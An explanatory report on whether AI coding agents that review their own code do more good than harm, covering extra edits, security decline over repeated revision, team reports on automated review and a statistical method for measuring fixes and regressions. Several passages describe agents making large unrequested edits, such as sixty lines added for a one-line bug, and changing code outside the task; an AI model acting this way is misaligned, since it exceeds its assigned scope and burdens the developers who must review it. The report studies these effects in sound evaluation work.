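Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess to 0.131. Added complexity, measured by a score that rises with branching and nesting, fell by 26.6%. The share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 points, so the instruction did not prevent necessary fixes. It is easy to add to a review prompt, but it might be less suitable where the right fix is large, which was never the case in these tasks.

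#### Larger patches in real projects

A large diff (the list of lines that a patch changes) is not always a sign of needless code. Goel and colleagues found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers on SWE-bench Verified, but only 21% of the extra edits were program code. Another 61% were in tests, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

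Most of the unneeded code came from writing the fix itself. Leftovers from debugging accounted for only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks, so a clean-up step that removes stray print statements and scratch files would do little to reduce it. Human developers left slightly more unneeded code than agents when the official tests alone decided what was needed, but agents left more when Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if removing it changed behaviour in the same way as undoing the developers' fix.

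For a separate review pass, the closest direct count comes from GPT-5.5's review of its SWE-bench drafts, which rewrote 86 patches that already passed.

In Kadam's comparison, a general instruction to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability warnings about every model's code when the model had only one call. A loop that sent the warnings back to the model reduced them, but a model acting as judge then rated the code lower.

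### Revising the same code again and again

Extra edits matter more when each round builds on the last. In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) had eight models write short Python programs and then change each one nine times. The changes, such as removing comments or avoiding recursion, were supposed to leave the results the same. Unlike the edits in a self-review, these were requested, but they show the risk of repeatedly modifying working code.

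Every model lost accuracy. GPT-5 ended with 20% fewer correct programs on HumanEval and 27% fewer on MBPP, a net loss of about 2.5 to 3.5% per change. Llama 3.1 8B lost about two thirds of its correct programs. Across all models, changes to the underlying method broke 20% to 23% of previously correct programs, and additions broke 16% to 18%. In Zhu and colleagues' example, GPT-5.4 made both kinds of change without being asked. However, the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and some programs failed because they no longer followed the required format.

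Code quality can also decline over the longer term. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure got worse. Telling agents to write good code improved their initial programs but did not slow the decline.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports the best-known figure on repeated revision: critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after a model tried to improve the code five times. The experiment continued for ten rounds and used prompts with different goals. Even when the prompt asked for better security, only 27% of the rounds produced a net improvement, and most of those were among the first three. The models fixed obvious weaknesses, such as missing input validation, but often introduced subtler ones later. The code also looked more sophisticated after each round,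 which could give a developer false confidence.

The 37.6% figure covers five successive changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of a normal self-review, which is a single inspection that can end with no change. The programs also became more complex, and some of the new vulnerabilities may have appeared because there was more code. The early improvements suggest that a single round with a specific security goal could still be useful.

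A later study, *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), measured security after every round of repair on Terraform files, which describe servers and networks. Each run could last up to five rounds, but the 5,968 runs contained only 4,440 steps from one round to the next. That is an average of less than one step per run, so few runs can have reached the fifth round. A harness that stops once the code works will seldom produce the long sequences in which the earlier study found the most damage.

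### Edits that repair what the tests miss

Farrag's corrections to the benchmark show that some changes that look unnecessary are improvements. In 82 cases, a reviewer's fix and the supposedly correct Python program gave different results on an automatically generated input. The task allowed that input in 64 cases, and its written requirement supported the fix in 57 and the original program in 2. The differences involved inputs that the examples did not cover, such as very large integers, negative numbers and text with unusual characters.

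These 82 cases came from only 28 programs, and the comparison leaves out fixes that failed the tests, so it doesn't show that 57 of every 64 review edits are improvements. But someone counting regressions from the tests alone would have missed all of these repairs and recorded the objections that led to them as mistakes.

Additional tests can be valuable for the same reason. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched programs and ran the tests that agents had added without being required to. Those tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing regression tests in the same files. They also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. Instructing agents to avoid every extra edit would remove some of this protection.

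An unrequested edit is much harder to justify when nobody can name an input that the original code handles wrongly. The 60 lines that GPT-5.4 added for a one-line bug might help with some unusual input, but the task didn't require them, and each added branch could introduce an error. In Farrag's experiment, a reviewer could confirm the useful objections by running the submitted program on a specific input and comparing the result with the written requirement. The coding agent had the tools to do this but ran the submitted program only once in 300 reviews.

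## Reports from teams that use automated review

Some companies that write most of their code with agents also use agents to review it, and a few have published figures. The figures cover real work on a far larger scale than any experiment, but most have no comparison group, so they show what happened after a team adopted automated review but not how much of it the review caused.

### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

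Anthropic's Claude Code team published the most detailed account, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), in October. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. The team wants most pull requests (proposed changes to the main code) to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without causing more incidents or reverts (undoing merged changes).

A typical change goes through these checks:

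1. Before the pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Once the pull request is open, automated tests run on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each reported bug. The system ranks the surviving reports by severity.
4. A separate pass looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
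5. A classifier judges the risk of the change and requires approval from nobody, one person or two people.
6. The required checks run again on the latest version of the main code with the change applied.
7. Anthropic's employees use the new version before a gradual release to customers.

An agent's approval never counts as a person's approval, and people always review changes to certain parts of the code, including billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated tests.

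The developer paddo (2026) points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that the account mentions no reviewing model other than Claude. The voting can only remove findings, so it should reduce false alarms but cannot catch a bug that every bug-hunting agent missed. If the voting agents share a blind spot with the bug-hunting agents, they may also discard a correct report or confirm a mistaken one.

The team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that does not raise its score. This is more checking than most teams do. But a reviewer that objects to everything would score well on a test set of only incidents, so the set would also need some sound code changes.

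#### Fifty rounds in one night

The team also reported trouble with its reviewers. According to InfoQ's summary, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

Suppose a review loop runs until a round produces no objections, and the reviewer raises a new one in 90% of rounds, whether about an old bug, a fault introduced by the last revision or a false alarm. The loop would last ten rounds on average, and about one change in 200 would take more than fifty. The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change. That limit is consistent with the experiments on repeated repair, where the first one or two rounds produced most of the gain.

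The team also found that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that the change had not touched. This can turn up real bugs. When Anthropic launched Code Review, one of the successes it cited was an existing bug in TrueNAS's open-source software, VentureBeat reported. But finding an old bug does not show whether the new change is correct, and if the agent fixes the old code in the same pull request, the approver has more to read. Anthropic's documentation has a separate label for such bugs, "Pre-existing", which lets a team handle them in another change.

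### Why falling reverts don't show that review works

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Better review may have contributed, but the tests, the models used to write the code, and other parts of the process also changed during those months.

Better drafts could account for the whole fall in reverts. Suppose 4% of finished changes have a serious fault and review catches half of them, so the team later reverts 2% of its changes. If a better model lowers the share of faulty changes to 2.4%, reverts fall to 1.2%, a drop of 40%, even though review still catches only half of the faulty changes.

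The number of reverts may not have fallen. If the team made exactly twice as many changes and the share it reverted was exactly 40% lower, it would have reverted 20% more changes than before. The share could also have fallen because agents now make many small, safe changes that people would not have bothered with.

The team can deal with a bad change by reverting it, fixing it in a later change, or turning off the new feature with a setting called a flag. A team that gets better at either of the last two will revert less often, even if its code and reviews are no better. The team also tracks incidents, which helps with this problem, but its headline figure covers only reverts.

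Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. In November 2026 it launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*).

Independent researchers found a similar pattern at a mid-sized software company, where they followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 (He, Agarwal and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026). In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, and it reached that goal in the tenth month. The load on each human reviewer doubled, and automated review soon covered more changes than human review. People increasingly approved changes without comment.

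The company's revert rate and post-merge repair rate stayed flat. Together with the Claude Code figures, this makes it less likely that having machines do most of the reading causes a large rise in reverted changes. The flat rates do not show that the automated reviews prevented any faults, because the company did not withhold them from a comparable set of changes.

### How common it is for agents to review their own code

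In a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. In total, 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe took part, and 325 finished the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if readers conclude that they need an independent reviewer.

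The 47% could include anything from a quick check in the same session to a separate review agent. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Few respondents are likely to know how well these practices work, since only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production.

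Public records show a much lower rate of AI review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests written by coding agents on GitHub. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had a visible review by an AI product. In 208,145 of those, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it.

The survey figure counts people whose organisations use the practice at all, while the GitHub figure counts individual changes. The GitHub figure also misses any review done before the pull request opens, such as the Claude Code team's first review. The GitHub records run only to April 2026, and the practice was growing fast. Pull requests reviewed by the same product rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third. A review by the same product may also use a different model, since one product can offer several.

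Three of the four products with enough data averaged 58 to 65% more review comments when reviewing their own work than when reviewing another product's. The difference came mainly from a few pull requests with many comments. These results show no sign that the products were lenient toward their own work, but the study did not check whether the comments were right.

### How often developers act on the comments

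*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 review comments by three agents in 341 Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved when someone on the project marked its discussion thread resolved. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) used a stricter measure, the share of suggestions that developers turned into code. Kodus sells a review tool, and its figures come from its own customers.

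| Reviewer | Comments or suggestions | What counted as accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | Thread marked resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | Thread marked resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | Thread marked resolved | 54.8% |
| Kodus | 180,739 | Suggestion became code | 33% |

The Kodus figure is an average over a period in which the monthly rate rose from 25% to 48%. Cynthia and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Goldman and others in which 60 to 70% of comments written by language models remained unresolved. Reported acceptance rates for automated review vary, and much of the variation probably comes from different definitions of acceptance.

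The reviewers also comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's concerned documentation or other ways to write the code. A developer can accept a suggested rewording in seconds, so Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that it is better at finding bugs.

#### Resolved does not mean repaired

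A developer can resolve a review thread without fixing the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, so the developer adds a check for negative numbers. The function now rejects −3 but still accepts zero.

Alenezi tested a simple rule that treats a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. In artificial histories of small Python programs, the rule wrongly treated the comment as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where the fault was still present. This figure matches Copilot's resolution rate only by coincidence, and it does not estimate how often the rule would be wrong in real projects, where people often mark threads as resolved themselves.

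Unresolved threads can be just as misleading. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 with a developer's reply. In 114, the developer had accepted or addressed the comment but hadn't marked the thread resolved. In 112, the developer said the code was intentional, often for reasons the agent couldn't see. In 67, the comment was wrong. Only about 7% of all unresolved comments had any reply, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

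False alarms are also hard to count when developers don't respond to them. Anthropic attaches buttons to its reviewer's comments so that developers can rate them, and uses the ratings to tune the reviewer. But VentureBeat points out that busy developers may ignore a bad comment, and then nobody records it as wrong.

Developers seem to accept suggestions from people more readily than suggestions from AI. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite studies of agent-written pull requests in which developers adopted AI suggestions far less often than human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports counts that suggest the same pattern. Agents made 88,011 code suggestions and people made 25,673, but the final sample of adopted suggestions contained 5,518 from agents and 3,467 from people. That sample includes only source code changes that the researchers' software could measure, so the counts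 don't give exact adoption rates.

All these figures come from settings where a developer could reject a comment. In an automatic self-review pass, no one checks the comments before the agent edits the code, so the agent may act on the kinds of suggestions these developers rejected, including changes to code that someone wrote that way deliberately.

### Time added to each change

Automated reviews usually arrive quickly. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the median time from opening a pull request to the first review by the same product was 4.7 minutes. People probably spend more time on the comments and any further revisions than on waiting for the review.

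Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 project maintainers, before and after they began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer, with maintainers who had not yet adopted it. After adoption, maintainers had about 14% more review comments per pull request and about 10% more pull requests to review. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer encourages people to submit more code. Maintainers might turn the reviewer on when they expect a busy period, which would account for some of the increase.

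Pull requests from people merged slightly faster with a Copilot review. At any given moment, an open one was about 4% more likely to merge if it had such a review, while one from an automated account was 21.5% less likely to. Most of these accounts follow fixed rules for routine jobs, and coding agents' accounts wrote only 1.7% of all the pull requests, so this slowdown is weak evidence about agents reviewing their own work.

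At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than other pull requests to go from the first human review to merging. This difference does not measure the time added by an automated review. In the LeadDev survey, 38% of respondents said review cycles had become slower since their organisations adopted AI, and 25% said they had become faster. Agents had increased the number and size of changes waiting for review, so the slowdown could have occurred without any automated reviewer.

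### One developer's log of second reviews

After Claude reviews a change, paddo has Codex, Grok or Gemini review it too. Claude checks each finding against the code and discards those it considers wrong. Paddo ran 51 of these second reviews between 20 September and 27 October 2026. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one.

One change in paddo's log counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read another user's files. Specific bugs like these make the log good evidence that a Claude review can pass code with serious faults, and that paddo's extra reviews were worth having on those changes.

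The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, so the 57% figure doesn't mean that Claude misses a serious bug in 57% of the changes it reviews. Some commits also landed between the two reviews, so Claude could not have caught the bugs they introduced. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only some of them.

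The log also can't show that the bugs were found because a different model reviewed the code. Claude reviewed at medium effort, and another Claude review in a fresh session might have found some of the same bugs. And paddo didn't run the reviews in the opposite order, so we don't know how many bugs Claude would have found in code that the other models had passed. In controlled tests with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, cross-model review helped when one model reviewed the other's code but did harm when they switched roles.

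A small benchmark by paddo better supports the idea that a model repeats its own mistakes. On one real change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company succeeded. The models were writing code, though, and a model that writes the correct version may still miss the fault when it reviews someone else's code.

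Claude judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong. It had already passed the code they objected to, so it may have dismissed some correct findings. The log doesn't record how many of the resulting edits broke working code. On the large pull request, each round of review found more refund bugs, and paddo suspects that the previous round's fixes introduced some of them.

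## How to measure the net effect on your own agent

Repair and breakage rates vary too much between settings for a team to rely on published figures. GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of its own wrong drafts on contest problems but 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified. A team can measure its own agent's repair and breakage rates by running the agent on old tasks with testable outcomes. This also provides the comparison group that most company reports lack.

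Suppose a team has 200 such tasks. Its agent's drafts pass the hidden tests on 150 of them, and each review costs 15 cents. All the figures for this team are invented.

### Choosing the tasks

Bugs that the team has already fixed make good tasks, because the fix often came with tests. Gao and colleagues used 24 real bugs of this kind, and accepted a bug only if its tests gave the same results three times in a row and the fix changed at most five files and 200 lines. The agent worked in a copy of the project that contained only the buggy version, so it could not find the fix in the project's history. Shen and colleagues also blocked their reviewer's internet access, except for the connection to the model, to keep it from downloading the fix.

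The tasks should be about as hard as the agent's normal work and include the information a developer would have. If nearly every draft fails, as in Shakhabov's experiment with issue titles, the results show almost nothing about regressions.

Two quick checks show whether the tests work. The accepted fix should pass them, and the unrepaired project should fail them. Yang, Xue and colleagues ran the first check on SWE-bench Verified tasks in *Done, But Still Working* (2026). The accepted fix passed in 293 of 304 tasks from two projects but in only 78 of 106 from seven others, and they dropped the tasks where it failed. The second check would have exposed the MBPP tests in Farrag's audit that never ran and so let 252 buggy programs pass.

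The team should develop the review instruction on separate tasks from those it uses to measure the effect. Yang and colleagues designed a rule that ends a run once the agent's own tests have passed twice on the same patch. The rule seemed to raise the share of solved tasks by 0.7 percentage points on the runs they used to design it, but it lowered that share by 1.0 to 1.7 points on later runs.

### Freezing the drafts and branching

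The agent writes each draft once. The harness saves the files, the conversation and the state of the environment, then starts three branches:

1. **No review.** The draft is the final version.
2. **Review.** The agent reviews the draft exactly as it would in normal use.
3. **Fresh attempt.** The same model starts again from the original project, using as many tokens as the review. The harness then chooses between the draft and the new version.

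In the third branch, the harness chooses between the draft and the fresh attempt using only information it would have in real work, such as the results of visible tests. If it always kept the fresh attempt, the branch would on average score the same as the draft.

A complete new attempt may cost more than a review. If it costs twice as much, the team can match spending by making new attempts on a random half of the tasks and keeping the draft for the rest. Equal limits do not guarantee equal spending. Zhai and colleagues allowed both of their Claude reviews up to 200 turns, and the guided one still used many more tokens.

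Saving the wrong version of the draft can distort all later results. Yang and colleagues first recorded patches with a command that left out staged changes, which are edits an agent has marked for its next commit. This lowered some models' measured success rates by up to 7 points. The official scoring software gave the same results, but only because they had given it the same incomplete patches. A safer method is to compare all the files, including new ones, with the original project.

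The harness should also score the draft and save the score before the review begins, without showing it to the agent. In five of Shakhabov's runs, an error during the review erased the draft's score.

The team needs to decide how to score unfinished reviews before it sees any results. If a crashed review would leave the draft in place in normal use, the draft's score should count as the task's score. Dropping these tasks can bias the comparison, since reviews may crash more often on hard tasks.

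### Scoring the branches

The same hidden tests score every branch. Nobody should look at the results until all the branches have finished, because the team may otherwise be tempted to change the instruction or stop early when the numbers look good.

Unstable tests create false fixes and false regressions. If correct code fails 1% of the time by chance, rescoring 150 correct drafts would produce one or two false regressions even if the review changed nothing. The harness can avoid most of these by reusing the draft's score whenever the review changes no files.

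For the rest, the team can run the tests three times on every distinct version and investigate any disagreement. Shen and colleagues ran both of their test suites three times on each patch before the reviews began. The team has to apply the same rule to every branch, because rerunning only the apparent regressions would remove false regressions but leave false fixes.

In the example, the review fixes 12 drafts and breaks 5:

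| | Passes after review | Fails after review |
|---|---|---|
| Draft passed | 145 | 5 |
| Draft failed | 12 | 38 |

Accuracy rises from 75% to 78.5%. The repair rate α is 12/50, or 0.24, and the breakage rate β is 5/150, or about 0.033. The break-even formula gives 87.8%, well above the agent's 75%.

The fresh-attempt branch fixes 9 drafts but fails 5 tasks that the draft got right, ending with 154 correct versions, compared with 157 after review. Most of the apparent benefit of reviewing could therefore come from spending more tokens. The two branches' results differ on 19 tasks. The review is correct on 11 of them and the fresh attempt on 8, which is far too close to show that either is better.

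### Could the gain be luck?

Only the 17 tasks whose result changed show whether the review does more good than harm, because the other 183 came out the same with or without it. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, each changed result would be like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 17 tosses is 7.2%. Doubling that to include 12 or more tails gives p ≈ 0.14.

This is the exact sign test, also known as the exact McNemar test, which Xiang and colleagues used for their reviews. It is somewhat cautious, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that a variant called mid-p is more likely to detect a real difference. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, and gives about 0.10 here. The team should choose one version before it sees the results.

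The review may still have an effect despite the p-value of 0.14, because an approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of half a point to a gain of 7.5 points. The break-even accuracy is also uncertain. An exact interval for the 12-to-5 split puts it between about 70% and 96%, a range that includes the agent's 75%.

#### How many tasks to run

The number of changed outcomes matters more than the number of tasks. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, lists how uneven the true split must be for the exact test to detect it 80% of the time. The last two columns show how many tasks would produce that many changed outcomes on average.

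| Changed outcomes | Split needed for 80% power | Tasks if 2% change | Tasks if 8.5% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96 to 4 | 300 | 71 |
| 9 | 91 to 9 | 450 | 106 |
| 12 | 87 to 13 | 600 | 141 |
| 15 | 84 to 16 | 750 | 176 |
| 20 | 80 to 20 | 1,000 | 235 |

If 20 outcomes change, at least 15 must be fixes, or at least 15 must be regressions, for p to fall below 0.05. If the true ratio is four fixes for every regression, at least 15 of the 20 will be fixes about 80% of the time. Zhai and colleagues found this four-to-one ratio, but only ten outcomes changed in their 500 tasks, so they would have needed about 1,000 tasks to get 20.

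The team's review changes 8.5% of outcomes, but its split is less even-handedly good, at 12 to 5. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a general formula for the number of tasks. With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, it becomes:

tasks = 7.85 × (c − g²) / g²

Here c is the share of outcomes that change, and g is the gain in accuracy the team wants to detect. With c = 0.085 and g = 0.035, the team needs about 540 tasks. Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut, adjusting the output of a calculator for unpaired samples, can give only half the required number.

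Fewer tasks are needed when the draft and its reviewed version come from the same run. On public leaderboards, Kotawala found that testing both models on the same questions typically roughly halved the number needed. Pairing within a single run can reduce it much further. Yang and colleagues needed 56 tasks to detect a two-point change when they compared stopping early with continuing the same run, but 1,184 when they used separate runs. The comparison with the fresh attempt loses most of this advantage, because a new attempt can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the review.

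Running the same 200 tasks five times gives steadier estimates, but the 1,000 results aren't independent, so the team should average the repeats for each task before calculating a confidence interval.

### Measuring what the tests miss

In the example, the review edits 35 of the 150 passing drafts, breaking five and leaving 30 still passing. For each edit, the harness can count the changed lines and list any files that the review changed but the draft had not. It should count program code separately from tests, documentation and comments. The median and the largest edit are more useful than the average, because one complete rewrite can skew the average.

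A long edit may still be necessary, so people have to judge the edits. They should see the task and both versions, labelled A and B in random order, without knowing which came from the review. For each difference, they decide whether the task required it, whether it fixes a real fault, and whether they would want it in the project. Two people should judge each edit independently, using rules the team wrote in advance.

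The judges may become too suspicious if every edit they see comes from a draft that already passed. When Shen and colleagues had models classify 27 false alarms, they mixed in 27 rejections of patches that were wrong. The team can likewise include edits that fixed failing drafts.

When a judge suspects a fault, someone should write a test for it and run it on the draft, the reviewed version and the accepted fix. The test's expected result must come from the task or the documentation, since Zhai and colleagues found that even the accepted fixes missed some behaviour that the bug reports or documentation supported. A new test can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the creators of SWE-ABS, the stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, found tests tied to details of the accepted fix in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed those tests.

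Suppose new tests show that three of the 30 edits repaired a real fault and one introduced a fault. The judges consider eight of the other 26 reasonable and 18 unnecessary. The team should report these counts separately from the 12 fixes and 5 regressions, since it wrote new tests only where the review had made an edit.

#### The cost of a net fix

Two hundred reviews at 15 cents each cost $30, or about $4.30 per net fix for the seven additional correct versions. That figure is as uncertain as the gain. It would be $2 at the upper end of the interval, and at the lower end the reviews would produce no net fixes.

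A developer's time may cost more than running the model. If a developer spends five minutes reading each of the 18 unnecessary edits, at $80 an hour, that adds $120 and brings the total cost per net fix to about $21. Waiting time also counts if someone needs the result before they can continue.

The experiment is fairly cheap at these prices. The reviews and equally expensive fresh attempts cost $60 together, and the original drafts, pilots and repeat runs are extra. In Shen and colleagues' study of Claude Opus 5.5, the reviews they analysed accounted for $23.30 of the $38.63 they spent on the model.

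### Errors that can reverse the result

Letting the hidden tests decide which drafts to review inflates the measured effect more than any other mistake. The example's review would then make its 12 fixes and no regressions, so accuracy would appear to rise to 81%. Yang and colleagues calculated that an agent could save 73% to 90% of the cost if it knew from the hidden tests when to stop, but their rule based on the agent's own tests saved only 23% in its main replication.

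A weak baseline can make almost any extra step look useful. Kadam compared 66 published techniques for improving code on the same model. By point estimates, 51 improved their main target over a single attempt. Only one clearly beat choosing the best of several attempts, and chance alone would produce about one such result. A review's score should also exclude anything the agent was instructed to optimise during the review, such as the number of style warnings.

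A few wrong labels can distort the result because so few outcomes change. Suppose the team checks its five regressions and decides that two came from unfair tests. The split becomes 12 fixes to 3 regressions, and p drops from 0.14 to 0.035. But some of the 12 fixes may depend on unfair tests too, and nobody has checked them. Shen and colleagues therefore rechecked the labels on all 90 of their patches, not only those where the reviewer disagreed. They changed 11 labels, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

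The net gain alone doesn't show how a review will perform as the agent improves. A cautious review that makes eight fixes and one regression has the same net gain of seven as the example's review, but its break-even accuracy is 96%. If the agent later gets 180 of 200 drafts right and the fix and regression rates stay the same, the original review would lose about one task and the cautious one would gain two. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) found a similar trade-off in arithmetic. One form of feedback corrected more wrong answers, while the other preserved every right one, and their final scores differed by at most one question.

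The score has to come from the final code, not from the quality of the review comments, because the agent may ignore a correct comment or respond to it with a bad edit.

### Deciding when to review and when to stop

A review pass is worth running if the value of its fixes exceeds the harm from its regressions plus its cost, and if a fresh attempt would not do as well for the same money. The review in the example produced 12 fixes and 5 regressions. If a regression does as much harm as a fix does good, the net benefit equals seven fixes, and the review pays for itself if each fix is worth more than $4.30, before counting reading time. If a regression does twice as much harm, the net benefit equals only two fixes, and each fix must be worth at least $15.

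With p at 0.14, the team could reasonably keep the review pass for now if bugs are expensive, while adding tasks to the experiment. It doesn't yet have good evidence that the review works better than a second attempt.

The team may do better by reviewing only some drafts. Suppose the agent's own tests pass on 120 tasks, where 108 drafts are correct, and do not pass on the other 80, where 42 are correct. If α and β are the same in both groups, reviewing the first group loses about 0.7 correct tasks on average and reviewing the second gains 7.7. The team could then skip reviews for the first group, saving 60% of the review cost and getting a slightly better result. The rates probably differ between the groups, so the team should count fixes and regressions in each and confirm the rule on new tasks.

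The harness should keep the draft if the reviewed version fails a visible test that the draft passed. It should also keep the draft if the reviewer cannot name an input the code handles wrongly or a requirement it misses. These rules will block some good repairs, so the team has to test them as part of the review. The benefit may be small. Yang and colleagues tried submitting the last version that had passed the agent's own tests instead of later edits that had not. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, their main model, by at most 0.4 points.

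A second round needs its own measurement. After the first round, the example has 157 correct versions and 43 wrong ones. If the easy repairs are gone and α has halved to 0.12, another round would fix about five and break about five, so the team would pay another $30 for no net gain.

Asking the agent whether it has finished may not help much. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test whether to submit, and it answered yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, its patch was already correct when it was asked.

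A fixed stopping rule can save money, but how much accuracy it costs depends on the agent. Yang and colleagues calculate the loss in accuracy as:

loss = share of runs stopped × share of those whose patch would have changed × net repairs per changed patch

With Qwen3.6-27B in the SWE-agent harness, the two-pass rule stopped 88% of runs. If those runs had continued, 40% would have changed their patch, and the number of repairs minus the number of breakages would have equaled 8% of the changed patches. The rule therefore lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. In a simpler harness, the same model changed its patch after only 10% of the stops, and the rule lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later edits broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised accuracy by 0.9 points.

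A team can measure the first two shares from ordinary runs, without hidden tests. The share of patches that a review changes also limits how much it can raise accuracy, so a review that changes only 3% of patches cannot add more than 3 points. The team should measure this share again when it changes the model, the harness or the review instruction, and repeat the full experiment if the share has moved or the drafts have become much more accurate.
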